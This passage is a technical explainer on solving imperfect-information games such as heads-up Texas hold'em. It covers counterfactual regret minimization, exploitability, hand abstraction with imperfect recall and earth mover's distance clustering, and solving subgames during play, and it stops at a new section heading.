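# Abstraction and search in imperfect-information games: from precomputed poker strategies to solving at decision time

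## Hidden-information games and the two ways to compute a strategy

In a game with hidden information, which game theorists call an imperfect-information game, players must act without knowing everything that has happened so far. Poker is one because each player holds cards the others can't see. Auctions and most negotiations also qualify, but chess doesn't, because both players see the whole board. Poker became the usual test case for computer programs that play these games, with an annual competition between programs from 2006 on. For most of that history, programs for large poker games computed a complete strategy before play started, nearly always for a smaller version of the game, and then looked up what to do. From 2017, the strongest programs also computed new strategies in the middle of a hand. Both methods use the same game theory and, mostly, the same algorithm.

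### Texas hold'em

Researchers mostly study the two-player form, heads-up Texas hold'em. Both players must bet before seeing any cards: the dealer posts the small blind and the opponent posts the big blind, worth two small blinds. Each player receives two private cards, and a round of betting follows. Three more betting rounds come after it: the flop, when three public cards go face up on the table, then the turn and the river, with one more public card each. A player who has to act can fold (give up the pot), call (match the opponent's bet, or "check" if there is nothing to match) or raise. If nobody folds, the players show their cards after the river, and the best five-card hand made from a player's two private cards and the five public ones wins. In limit hold'em every bet has a fixed size and each round allows at most four of them. In no-limit hold'em a player may bet any whole number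 of chips from a minimum up to everything they have. The competition version gives both players 20,000 chips at the start of every hand, with a big blind of 100. ("Hand" means both a player's cards and one complete deal of the game.)

### Strategies, equilibrium and exploitability

A game tree has a branch for every possible deal and every possible action, and a payoff at the end of each path. In poker, the player to act usually doesn't know which point of the tree the game has reached. Kuhn poker, for example, is a toy game with three cards (jack, queen, king), one card per player and a single bet. A player who holds the queen can't tell whether the opponent has the jack or the king, so the player has to treat those two points in the tree the same. An information set is a set of game situations that a player cannot tell apart when choosing an action. Kuhn poker has 12 information sets (Neller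 and Lanctot, 2013, *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*).

A strategy gives a probability for each available action at every information set. A strategy that spreads probability over more than one action is called a mixed strategy. Good poker needs mixed strategies because an opponent who knows that a player bets only with strong cards will fold to every bet.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. It's an especially useful target in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's winnings are the other's losses. All equilibria of such a game have the same expected payoffs, and a player who plays an equilibrium strategy and takes both seats equally often can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. However, an equilibrium strategy isn't tailored to exploit a particular opponent's mistakes.

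Exploitability is how far a strategy falls short of this. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it as

$$exp(\sigma_i) = u_i(\sigma^*) - u_i(\sigma_i, BR(\sigma_i))$$

Here $u_i(\sigma^*)$ is what player $i$ earns when both sides play an equilibrium, and $BR(\sigma_i)$ is the best response, the opposing strategy that earns the most against $\sigma_i$. Suppose someone plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The best response is to play paper every time, which wins 40% of games and loses 30%. Equilibrium play earns zero, so the exploitability is 0.1 per game.

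Poker papers measure exploitability and win rates in thousandths of a big blind per hand, written mbb/h (or mbb/g, for "per game"). Poker players count big blinds per 100 hands, and one of those is 10 mbb/h. According to Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, a professional hopes to win at least 50 mbb/h, while a player who folds every hand loses 750, giving up the big blind in half the hands and the small blind in the other half. A strategy with an exploitability above 750 therefore does worse against its worst-case opponent than always folding would. To judge how small an exploitability has to be before it stops mattering, Bowling, Burch and colleagues, in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, imagined a perfect opponent playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. Even over that lifetime, an edge of less than about 1 mbb/h in limit hold'em would be indistinguishable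 from luck at the usual 95% confidence.

### Public states, ranges and subgames

In a made-up example on the river, the public cards are K♠ 9♠ 4♦ 2♣ 7♥, the pot holds 100 chips, and the first player to act bets 100. The public state is everything both players have seen, which here means the five public cards and all the betting so far.

A range is the probability distribution over the private hands a player may hold at a public state. Suppose the bettor is equally likely to have reached the river with a pair of kings, which makes the best possible hand on this board, or with Q♠ J♠, which needed one more spade and missed. If the bettor's strategy is to always bet the kings and to bet the missed hand one time in three, then by Bayes' rule the range after the bet is 75% kings and 25% bluffs. A real range can include as many as 1,081 hands here, but the calculation is the same.

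Suppose the opponent holds a pair of aces, which beats the bluff but loses to the kings. Calling risks 100 chips to win 200, so it earns $0.25 \times 200 - 0.75 \times 100 = -25$ chips on average, and folding is better. If the bettor's strategy had been to bet the missed hand every time, the range would be half kings and half bluffs, and the same call would earn 50 chips on average. The opponent sees the same cards and bets in both cases, but the right decision depends on how the bettor would have played other hands.

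A subgame is the rest of the game from a public state on, including every private hand the players may hold. In poker, the public cards and the bets so far determine the subgame. In the example, it contains the opponent's fold, call or raise, and any reply to a raise, for every hand either player may hold, not just the aces. The dependence on ranges is also why a program can't safely ignore earlier play when it solves a subgame.

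### How big the games are

Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, counted both forms of hold'em exactly. The limit game has about $3.2 \times 10^{14}$ information sets. Nearly all of them are on the river, where there are about 56 billion combinations of private and public cards from one player's point of view, each with 5,670 betting sequences that lead to a decision. Because suits have no rank in poker, a program can merge deals that differ only in the naming of suits without losing anything. This reduces the 1,326 possible starting hands to 169 and the whole game to $1.38 \times 10^{13}$ information sets.

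The competition version of no-limit hold'em has $6.4 \times 10^{161}$ information sets, or $2.8 \times 10^{160}$ after merging those that differ only by a relabeling of suits. Published counts differ by a factor of ten or more depending on whether they include this merging. For comparison, Go has around $10^{170}$ decision points.

The gap between the two games comes mostly from the number of possible bet sizes, not from the cards. In 2009 the competition used blinds of 1 and 2 dollars and stacks of 400 dollars, a game with about $1.4 \times 10^{48}$ information sets. The next year it moved to blinds of 50 and 100 dollars and stacks of 20,000 dollars. The deck was the same and stacks were still 200 big blinds deep, but players could now choose among up to 20,000 bet sizes instead of at most 400. That change alone multiplied the number of information sets by more than $10^{100}$.

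### Counterfactual regret minimization

The standard algorithm for approximating an equilibrium in these games is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced it in 2007 in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* and used it to solve simplified poker games a hundred times larger than earlier methods could handle. Most of the major poker programs have since used variants of CFR, as have later search systems, according to *GPU-Accelerated Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2024).

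The building block is a rule called regret matching. Regret for an action is what that action would have earned minus what the player actually earned. Neller and Lanctot work through an example in rock-paper-scissors, with a dollar at stake. A player chooses rock, the opponent chooses paper, and the player loses 1. Paper would have drawn, so the regret for paper is 1. Scissors would have won, so the regret for scissors is 2, and the regret for rock is 0. The rule is to play each action next time in proportion to its accumulated positive regret:

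$$\sigma^{T+1}(a) = \frac{R^{T,+}(a)}{\sum_{b} R^{T,+}(b)}$$

So in the second game the player throws rock with probability 0, paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. Suppose the player throws scissors and the opponent throws rock. The new regrets for rock, paper and scissors are 1, 2 and 0, which bring the running totals to 1, 3 and 2. The probabilities for the third game are therefore 1/6, 3/6 and 2/6. If no action has positive total regret, the player chooses uniformly at random.

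CFR applies this rule separately at every information set while the program plays against itself. In each iteration, the program turns the stored regrets into a current strategy at every information set. It then walks down the game tree, tracking how likely each player is to reach each point, and carries the payoffs back up. At each information set, it subtracts the value of the current mix from the value of each action. It multiplies the difference by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring the game there if the player were trying to get there, and adds the result to the action's stored regret. The regret is called counterfactual because of this "if". For example, if raising would have earned 2 chips more than the current mix, in a situation that chance and the opponent produce one time in ten, the stored regret for raising goes up by 0.2.

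CFR's output is the average of the strategies over all iterations. The last strategy may be far from equilibrium, because strategies vary a good deal from one iteration to the next. Neller and Lanctot call this the most commonly misunderstood thing about CFR. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) contrasts it with playing an opponent who always chooses rock, where regret matching settles on paper from the second round and the current strategy is the right one to use. In self-play the opponent's strategy changes too, and it is the average that approaches equilibrium. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that if both players' average regret is below $\varepsilon$, their average strategies are within $2\varepsilon$ of an equilibrium. They also proved that the bound on average regret shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of iterations, so halving it takes four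 times as many iterations. *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025) notes that in practice these algorithms often do much better than the worst case.

Memory is the harder limit. Between iterations, CFR has to store the accumulated regret and the running total for the average strategy for every action at every information set, so storage grows in line with the number of information sets. Johanson put the requirement for limit hold'em at 523 terabytes with standard double-precision numbers, even after merging suits. No-limit needs about $10^{138}$ yottabytes (a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes), which no improvement in hardware will provide.

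### Abstract, solve, translate

One way around the problem is to solve a different game. In *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, Johanson (2016) calls this method Abstraction-Solving-Translation, and Sandholm (2015) describes the same three stages in *Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games*.

1. Build an abstraction, a smaller game made by merging information sets or removing actions. Similar hands go together into a bucket, which the small game treats as one hand, and only a few bet sizes remain.
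2. Solve the abstraction with CFR or another equilibrium-finding algorithm. The result is the blueprint, a strategy for the whole game.
3. During play, find the bucket for the actual cards, match the opponent's actual bet to one the abstraction contains (action translation), look up the stored probabilities and draw an action at random.

Almost all the computation happens before the first hand. Zinkevich and colleagues sorted limit hold'em hands into ten buckets per round, subdividing each earlier bucket as new cards arrived, which cut the game to 57 million information sets. Two billion iterations on four processors took just under 14 days. The resulting strategy could be exploited for 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand (the small bet equals the big blind in this game), but that figure applies only within the abstract game, where opponents are limited to the same buckets.

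Limit hold'em is just small enough to compute a strategy for without any abstraction beyond merging suits. Bowling and colleagues did this with CFR+, a faster variant of CFR, compressing the stored numbers and keeping them on disk. The computation ran for 68.5 days on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each and used 10.9 terabytes of disk space. The finished strategy had an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/h. During play, a program with a precomputed strategy only needs to look up the right entry in a table, although for unabstracted limit hold'em the table would fill 33 terabytes at one byte per action.

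### Solve the current subgame during play

The alternative is decision-time search, which means computing or improving the strategy for the current situation during play.

1. Keep track of the public state, the program's own range, and either the opponent's range or the value the opponent could expect with each possible hand.
2. When it is time to act, build the tree of the current subgame from the real cards and the real bets. The tree can still leave out most future bet sizes, and it can stop before the end of the hand if the program has some estimate of what the positions beyond that point are worth.
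3. Solve this tree with CFR.
4. Draw an action from the probabilities for the cards the program actually holds, update its range by Bayes' rule, and start again at the next decision.

DeepStack, Moravčík and colleagues' program for no-limit hold'em, follows this pattern at every decision and discards the computed strategy after each action. Its trees had around $10^7$ decision points, and it solved each tree in under five seconds on a single consumer graphics card. It still needed preparation, because it used neural networks to estimate the value of later positions. The team trained these networks beforehand on 10 million randomly generated turn situations and 1 million flop situations, all of which a program first had to solve.

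A program can also compute its strategy partly before play and partly during it. Libratus, the no-limit poker program that Brown and Sandholm built, started from a blueprint strategy computed in an abstraction, then solved a finer-grained version of the subgames it reached.

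## Grouping hands by strength

To build an abstraction of poker, a researcher has to choose which hands the smaller game will treat as one. If a program merges only deals that are identical except for the naming of suits, an equilibrium of the smaller game is also an equilibrium of the real one. Researchers call this kind of merging lossless.

The GameShrink algorithm finds lossless merges automatically. Its main success was with Rhode Island hold'em, a test game with one private card per player, two public cards, three betting rounds and a game tree of 3.1 billion nodes. Before CFR, researchers usually computed equilibria by linear programming, which maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. According to *Better Automated Abstraction Techniques for Imperfect Information Games* (Gilpin and Sandholm, 2007), that method could handle game trees of about a million nodes. After GameShrink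 merged the equivalent deals, a linear program could solve Rhode Island hold'em exactly.

Merging hands that differ only by a relabeling of suits doesn't shrink Texas hold'em enough. Four suits can be relabeled in only 24 ways, so this reduces the number of deals by a factor of 24 at most. On the river, it reduces the 56 billion combinations of private and public cards to 2,428,287,420, according to *Evaluating State-Space Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Burch and colleagues, 2013). Johanson and colleagues describe an abstraction with a thousand river buckets as small and one with a million as large. The average bucket therefore holds between about 2,400 and 2.4 million combinations that differ by more than suit labels, so the bucketing is lossy.

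### Bins, buckets and the PsOpti programs

The first lossy groupings were simple. In *Towards Approximately Optimal Poker* (2000), Shi and Littman ranked the 200 possible hands in a game with one betting round and divided the ranking into bins. They then solved the game as if each player received a bin instead of a hand, with the higher bin winning. With only 20 bins, the strategy did almost as well as an optimal one over 100,000 games against an optimal opponent. Games with several rounds are harder, because four cards to a flush are worth little now but may soon be worth a lot. For these games, Shi and Littman ranked each partial hand by the average value of the complete hands it could become. They reported encouraging results on several medium-size poker games in *Abstraction Methods for Game Theoretic Poker* (2001).

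In *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker* (2003), Billings, Burch and colleagues applied the same idea to limit hold'em. Their PsOpti programs (for "pseudo-optimal") used six or seven buckets per player in each round. All but one held hands of similar strength, with narrower buckets for the strongest hands. The last held weak hands with high potential, such as flush or straight draws. When the team compared solutions with and without this bucket, they found that most bluffs came from it. This makes sense because a bluff with a drawing hand can still win if the opponent calls.

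The abstract game uses buckets instead of cards. It assigns each player a bucket and moves the players to a new pair of buckets whenever the real game would reveal public cards. The team estimated the probabilities of moving between pairs by enumerating or sampling real deals. Seven buckets per player give 49 possible pairs, but even this game was too large for the team's linear programs when it included all four betting rounds. The team therefore solved models of up to three rounds and joined them.

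PsOpti1 took its preflop strategy from Alex Selby's solution of a game in which all betting stops before the flop. For the later rounds it used four separately solved models, one for each pot size the preflop betting could produce. Each model assumed that both players could hold any hand with equal probability, as if a preflop raise revealed nothing about the raiser's cards. PsOpti2 was meant to fix this. The team solved a three-round model that started before the flop and used its strategy to work out both players' ranges after each of seven preflop betting sequences. They then solved a separate later-round model for each sequence, with the matching ranges as input.

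PsOpti2 should have been the better approximation, but it lost to PsOpti1 by 90 mbb/h. Billings and colleagues later found programming errors in PsOpti2 and signs that its preflop buckets were flawed, so the match is poor evidence about the value of tracking ranges. Both programs were still a large advance on earlier programs. PsOpti1 won 57 mbb/h over 46,479 hands against human volunteers of mixed ability. It lost 48 mbb/h to Gautam Rao, one of the world's best players of this form of poker, in a match of about 7,000 hands, which was too short to rule out luck.

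### Expected hand strength

Later programs used formulas to define buckets instead of defining them manually. On the river, hand strength (HS) is the probability of beating an opponent's hand drawn uniformly at random, given the public cards. On earlier rounds, expected hand strength, or E[HS], is the average HS over all possible deals of the remaining public cards.

Hands with similar average strength can differ in how their final strength is distributed. Johanson and colleagues compare a pair of fours, 4♠ 4♥, with J♠ T♠ before the flop. Their E[HS] values are 0.570 and 0.575, so almost any grouping by E[HS] puts them together. But the fours usually finish with a strength close to their average, while jack-ten almost never does, because the public cards make it either strong or weak.

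A simplified example with invented strengths shows what this does to the numbers. One card is still to come, and the player can't see 46 cards. A small pair will have a strength of 0.47 whichever card arrives. A flush draw will have a strength of 0.98 if one of the nine remaining cards of its suit arrives, and 0.35 otherwise. For the draw,

$$E[HS] = \frac{9 \times 0.98 + 37 \times 0.35}{46} \approx 0.473$$

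The draw and the pair are nearly equal in strength, but a good player treats them differently. With the draw, the player can bluff with a chance of improving, then bet again or give up once the last card is known. A player holding the pair has little to gain from a large pot and mostly wants to reach a showdown cheaply. If the two hands share a bucket, the program has to play them the same way.

Expected squared hand strength, E[HS²], averages the square of HS instead, which gives extra weight to the outcomes where the hand becomes very strong. In the example it is 0.221 for the pair and 0.286 for the draw. The general relation is

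$$E[HS^2] = (E[HS])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(HS)$$

so between two hands with equal E[HS], the one with the more variable future scores higher. This is only a partial fix, because E[HS²] is still a single number. A made hand with a constant strength of 0.535 also scores 0.286, so the draw has moved away from one made hand and landed next to a slightly stronger one. Comparing the whole distribution of final strengths avoids the problem.

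A program also needs a rule for where to divide the buckets. Percentile bucketing sorts the hands by a measure and divides the list into buckets with equal numbers of hands. Programs can also nest two measures. For example, they can divide the hands into five buckets by E[HS²] and then split each bucket in two by E[HS], which gives ten. Nesting can separate the draw from the 0.535 hand, since their E[HS] values differ. Hyperborean, the University of Alberta's competition program, used nested percentile buckets from 2007 to 2009.

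Equal-sized buckets ignore how different the hands inside them are. GameShrink has a lossy mode that merges hands whose difference is below a threshold, but Gilpin and Sandholm found serious faults in it. If hand A resembles B and B resembles C, the algorithm groups all three, even when A and C have little in common. The user can't set the number of buckets directly, and one run on a three-round version of Texas hold'em took over a month. They replaced it with *k*-means clustering, which places *k* centers on the scale of hand values and assigns each hand to the nearest center. It then moves each center to the average of its hands and reassigns the hands, repeating these two steps until the centers stop moving.

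Their computer could handle 15 buckets before the flop, 225 on the flop and 900 on the turn. They used optimization to choose how many of the 225 flop buckets to give each preflop bucket, minimizing the expected error. However the turn buckets were divided, each flop bucket got an average of only four, so most of the abstraction's detail went into recording the player's hand on earlier rounds.

### Letting the player forget

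In a game with perfect recall, players remember everything they have observed and done. Once an abstraction with this property puts two hands in different buckets, it has to keep them apart for the rest of the game. With ten buckets on each round, it has 10,000 bucket sequences by the river, but a player with a given history can distinguish only ten levels of strength on that round. Many of the sequences also overlap in strength, because a weak hand that improved may now be as strong as one that was always strong.

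In an imperfect-recall abstraction, the player forgets earlier buckets but still remembers the betting. The program regroups all hands on each round by their current strength, so the same 10,000 river buckets can represent 10,000 different levels of strength. The real game still has perfect recall, so the program can always work out which bucket its cards belong to.

Forgetting also lets designers move buckets between rounds. Memory use depends on the number of buckets multiplied by the number of betting sequences that reach them, and far more sequences reach the river than the flop. In limit hold'em with up to four bets per round, removing one river bucket frees enough memory for nine on the turn or 81 on the flop. Johanson and colleagues used the same distribution-based clustering to build three abstractions of almost exactly the same size, about 57.3 million information sets each. They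 then used an algorithm called CFR-BR to search for the least exploitable strategy that each abstraction could represent.

| Recall | Preflop buckets | Flop buckets | Turn buckets | River buckets | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perfect | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 84.0 |
| Imperfect | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 89.8 |
| Imperfect | 169 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 64.8 |

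Forgetting alone made the result slightly worse. The improvement came from giving up a tenth of the river buckets in exchange for a lossless first round and much finer buckets on the flop and turn. With perfect recall, 169 preflop buckets would have left room for only four new buckets in each later round.

### The guarantees that imperfect recall gives up

In 2009, Waugh, Zinkevich and colleagues introduced these abstractions to poker in *A Practical Use of Imperfect Recall* and used a small game to show what can go wrong. One player, the picker, chooses left or right and tells the other, the guesser. The guesser can drop out and lose 1, or continue. A guesser who continues forgets what the picker said and has to name the direction, winning 2 if right and losing 10 if wrong.

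The guesser has two sensible plans: drop out on "left" and otherwise answer "right", or the reverse. Neither plan leads to a wrong answer. A guesser who flips a coin before the game to choose between them earns 0.5 on average, whatever the picker does. But CFR stores and averages probabilities separately at each information set. Averaging the two plans this way makes the guesser continue half the time and then name a direction at random, which earns −2.5 on average. A guesser who can randomize only at each decision can't guarantee better than −1, and the game has no equilibrium in such strategies.

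The proof that CFR approaches an equilibrium relies on the average strategy earning the average of the payoffs, which is not guaranteed in imperfect-recall games. The standard linear program is undefined for these games, and solving them exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. CFR can still run on poker abstractions that forget earlier buckets, but without its usual guarantee. A later proof covers one class of imperfect-recall games. Johanson and colleagues note that this class leaves out the abstractions poker programs typically use, so the case for imperfect recall in poker rests on experiments.

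### How imperfect recall performed

Waugh and colleagues first compared three limit hold'em programs with about 23 million information sets each. One had perfect recall, one forgot only its preflop bucket, and one forgot its earlier bucket on every round. The three programs tied. Imperfect recall helped in limit only when the team used the saved space to add information about the type of public cards. Hand strength doesn't distinguish a player with good private cards from one relying on strong shared cards, and the right amount of bluffing depends on that difference. With 20 categories of flop added, programs of roughly 118 million information sets played about as well as a perfect-recall program nearly twice as large.

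In no-limit, forgetting alone was enough to make a program stronger. The smaller program that forgot its earlier bucket on every round beat a perfect-recall program about five times its size by 134 mbb/h, with a margin of error of up to 64. Waugh and colleagues suggest this is because a player facing an all-in bet mainly needs to know how strong their current hand is. Imperfect-recall programs from this work won a limit event and the no-limit event at the 2008 computer poker competition. Against the weakest program in the no-limit test, however, the larger perfect-recall program won 435 mbb/h, while its imperfect-recall counterpart won 386.

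Johanson and colleagues ran a broader test in limit hold'em, comparing perfect-recall and imperfect-recall versions of six ways of grouping hands. Every imperfect-recall program beat every perfect-recall one over 10 million hands per pairing. In five of the six groupings, CFR-BR also found a less exploitable strategy with imperfect recall. The exception was percentile bucketing based only on expected strength. There, imperfect recall raised the CFR-BR strategy's loss to a worst-case opponent from 89.6 to 94.8 mbb/h, even though the ordinary CFR strategy with imperfect recall had beaten its perfect-recall counterpart by 8.8 mbb/h.

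According to Sandholm, the leading algorithm for grouping hands by 2015 combined imperfect recall with clustering on probability distributions. In 2026, Fu, Yin and colleagues argued in *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* that such methods discard too much information. A low flush completed on the river and three of a kind held since the flop may be equally strong against a random hand, but they lose to different parts of an opponent's actual range, and the history of each hand helps to distinguish them. Fu and colleagues worked out the finest grouping possible using only current and future outcomes, then built a finer one that also uses the hand's history. The finer grouping consistently produced better strategies in their hold'em experiments.

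## Clustering hands by earth mover's distance

A flush draw and a small pair can have the same average strength, and any other single number will also give some different hands the same value. Later programs therefore compared hands by the full distribution of their possible final strengths. Before the river, a program can deal out the remaining public cards in every possible way, compute the hand strength (HS) at the end of each deal, and count how often each level of strength occurs. This gives a histogram of strengths from 0 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), where the height of each bar is the probability that the hand finishes in that range. The average of the histogram is the expected hand strength, E[HS].

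To group hands by their histograms, a program needs to measure how different two histograms are, and comparing them bar by bar works badly.

### Moving probability along a line

Earth mover's distance (EMD) treats each histogram as a row of piles of earth. It is the least work needed to turn one row into the other, counting the amount moved times the distance moved. Fu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *KrwEmd*, write the general definition as a linear program:

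$$\mathrm{EMD}(p,q)=\min_{f\ge 0}\sum_i\sum_j f_{ij}\,d_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j f_{ij}=p_i,\;\; \sum_i f_{ij}=q_j$$

Here $f_{ij}$ is the amount moved from bar $i$ of the first histogram to bar $j$ of the second, and $d_{ij}$ is the ground distance between those bars, which is the amount that each unit moved between them adds to the total. The two constraints require all the earth to leave the first histogram and the right amount to arrive at each bar of the second.

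Strength histograms are an easy case because their bars lie along a line. Consider the border between two neighboring bars. If the first histogram has 0.9 of its probability to the left of the border and the second has 0.6, then 0.3 has to cross. Every unit that crosses a border travels one bar width, so the total work is the sum of these gaps:

$$\mathrm{EMD}(p,q)=\sum_k |P_k-Q_k|$$

$P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the cumulative probabilities up to and including bar $k$. A program can compute the distance in a single pass over the bars.

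Here are two made-up hands, a pair and a draw, each with a five-bar histogram. The pair usually finishes with medium strength and the draw usually finishes weak or strong, but both have an E[HS] of 0.5.

| Final strength | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pair | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Draw | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Pair, cumulative | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
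| Draw, cumulative | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Gap | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 1.4 bar widths. Moving the earth directly gives the same answer. Filling the draw's leftmost bar takes 0.7 units of work, because 0.1 of the earth moves one bar and 0.3 moves two bars. The right side is a mirror image, so the total is 1.4.

A stronger pair has bars of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Its histogram is the first pair's shifted one bar to the right, so the EMD between them is 1. The bar-by-bar measure, known as L2 distance, squares the difference in each bar, adds the squares and takes the square root. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, another common choice, is the largest gap between the two histograms' cumulative probabilities.

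| Distance from the pair to | Stronger pair | Draw |
|---|---:|---:|
| EMD | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| L2 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both alternatives put the draw closer to the pair than the stronger pair is. They measure how much probability is in a different place but not how far away that place is. Narrower bars make L2 worse. With bars 0.02 wide, a hand that always finishes at 0.51 has no bar in common with one that always finishes at 0.53, so L2 puts them as far apart as hands that finish at 0.51 and 0.99.

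Johanson and colleagues give an example with four real starting hands:

| Hands compared | Difference in E[HS] | EMD |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4♠4♥ and 6♠6♥ | 0.063 | 3.101 |
| T♠J♠ and Q♠K♠ | 0.059 | 3.103 |
| 4♠4♥ and T♠J♠ | 0.005 | 6.212 |
| 6♠6♥ and Q♠K♠ | 0.001 | 5.286 |

A program that sorts these four hands into two buckets by EMD puts the two pairs together and the two suited hands together. If it uses E[HS] instead, it puts the fours with jack-ten and the sixes with king-queen.

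The EMD values must be in bar widths, since some exceed 1, the largest possible distance on a scale from 0 to 1. They are consistent with bars about 0.02 wide. In one dimension, EMD is never smaller than the difference between the two averages. For the two pairs, that difference accounts for nearly all of the EMD, which is 3.1 bars, or 0.062. The EMD between the fours and jack-ten is about 0.12, roughly 25 times the difference in their averages.

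### Clustering histograms

Once there is a distance between hands, *k*-means clustering can form the buckets as it does for single strength values, except that each center is a histogram. The program assigns each hand to the nearest center by EMD, replaces each center with the bar-by-bar average of its hands' histograms, and repeats until no hand changes bucket.

The result depends on the starting centers. Suppose we add a second draw, with bars of 0.3, 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, to the three made-up hands above and want two buckets. If the two pairs are the starting centers, the first draw joins the pair, because it is 1.4 from the pair and 1.6 from the stronger pair. The second draw joins the stronger pair, because it is 1.5 from the pair and 1.3 from the stronger pair. After the centers move to the averages, every hand is still nearest to its own center, so the algorithm stops with each pair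 sharing a bucket with a draw. If the starting centers are the pair and the first draw instead, the algorithm ends with both pairs in one bucket and both draws in the other. This clustering is better, because the distances from hands to their centers add up to 1.5 instead of 2.7.

Johanson and colleagues guard against this by running the clustering several times and by choosing starting centers with k-means++, which picks them one at a time and favors hands far from the centers already chosen. They also skip many distance calculations. If two centers are more than twice as far apart as a hand is from the first, the hand can't be closer to the second, so they don't calculate its distance to the second.

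### What EMD added in limit hold'em

On the river, all the cards are out, so each histogram is a single spike and the EMD between two hands is just the difference in their strength. Johanson and colleagues therefore built a different feature for that round. They used EMD to sort the 169 starting hands into eight clusters, then computed each hand's chance of beating a random opponent hand from each cluster. A pair of fours and jack-ten suited have almost the same strength against a random hand, but against the cluster of high pairs (eights or better) the fours win 18% of the time and jack-ten wins 32%. L2 is reasonable for comparing these lists of eight numbers because they are separate win rates, not probability spread along a scale.

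They tested the features in limit hold'em with imperfect-recall abstractions, in which the player forgets earlier buckets. Each abstraction had 169 buckets before the flop and 9,000 on every later round. "Percentile" in the table means equal-sized buckets based on E[HS²] and E[HS]. The win rate is the average against all eleven other programs. The exploitability is that of the least exploitable strategy the CFR-BR algorithm found in each abstraction.

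| First three rounds | River | Win rate (mbb/h) | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Percentile | Percentile | 1.4 | 94.8 |
| Percentile | Opponent clusters | 7.3 | 85.3 |
| Opponent clusters | Percentile | 11.9 | 88.5 |
| EMD | Percentile | 15.1 | 80.6 |
| Opponent clusters | Opponent clusters | 17.8 | 73.1 |
| EMD | Opponent clusters | 21.2 | 64.8 |

Switching the first three rounds from percentiles to EMD lowered exploitability by 14 or 20 mbb/h, depending on the river feature. The program with EMD and opponent clusters also beat each of the others head to head.

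The gain depends on having enough buckets. In perfect-recall abstractions of the same total size, each hand could go into one of only ten new buckets per round. EMD with percentile river buckets was then slightly more exploitable than percentiles alone (90.7 against 89.6 mbb/h), and EMD with opponent clusters was only 6 mbb/h less exploitable than percentiles. When Johanson and colleagues varied the size of the abstractions, the advantage of the EMD-based ones grew with size. Gilpin and Sandholm had similarly found that buckets based on averages did better in small abstractions, while buckets based on distributions did better in larger ones. This is probably because a program with ten buckets needs most of them to separate strong hands from weak ones.

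### When the strength becomes known

A histogram of final strengths doesn't show when the player will learn the outcome. Suppose two hands on the flop each have an even chance of finishing with a strength of 0.9 or 0.1. The turn card settles hand X's strength, while hand Y's depends only on the river card. Their final histograms are identical, so the EMD between them is zero. But X is the better hand, because its owner has to pay for only one more round of betting before finding out. *Potential-aware automated abstraction of sequential games* (Gilpin, Sandholm and Sørensen, 2007) used this argument for a method that follows hands round by round.

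Their method describes each hand by a histogram of its chances of moving into each bucket of the next round. Hand X moves into a strong turn bucket half the time and a weak one half the time, while hand Y always moves into a bucket of undecided hands. The histograms have to cover buckets rather than exact deals because two different starting hands never lead to the same later combination of private and public cards. Histograms over exact deals would therefore never overlap, and every hand would be equally far from every other.

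Since each round's histograms depend on the next round's buckets, the clustering runs backwards from the river. For the preflop buckets it goes as follows:

1. Cluster all 2.8 billion river combinations into 5 groups by their probability of winning.
2. For each of the 305 million turn combinations, count how often the river card leads to each of the 5 groups. Cluster these histograms into 10 groups.
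3. Do the same for the 26 million flop combinations, using histograms over the 10 turn groups, to get 20 flop groups.
4. Do the same for the 1,326 starting hands, using histograms over the 20 flop groups, to get the 20 preflop buckets.

The flop groups in step 3 serve only to build the preflop buckets. To make the actual flop buckets, the program repeats the backward pass once for each preflop bucket, using only the deals that can follow from it. An optimization step then divides 800 flop buckets among the preflop buckets to minimize total clustering error. Some preflop buckets receive 18 and others as many as 51. The same procedure produces 4,800 turn buckets, which the program divides into 28,800 river buckets by winning probability alone, since no cards are left to come.

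Gilpin and colleagues used a gradient method instead of CFR to solve the resulting abstraction of limit hold'em, which allowed three raises per round instead of four. This took 24 days on four processors. Their program, GS3, beat all seven of the strongest earlier programs they could find. It won 71 mbb/h against one version of Hyperborean, which had won the 2006 competition, and 222 mbb/h against its own predecessor GS2, which had clustered hands by winning probability. The closest match was against Sparbot, a commercial program based on the PsOpti work. GS3 won that match by 33 mbb/h over 200,000 hands (95% confidence interval 10 to 56).

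These matches don't isolate the value of the new buckets, because GS3 was also the first program to solve all four betting rounds together, whereas GS2 had joined two separately solved phases. Some of the 222 mbb/h probably came from that change.

### Distances between buckets

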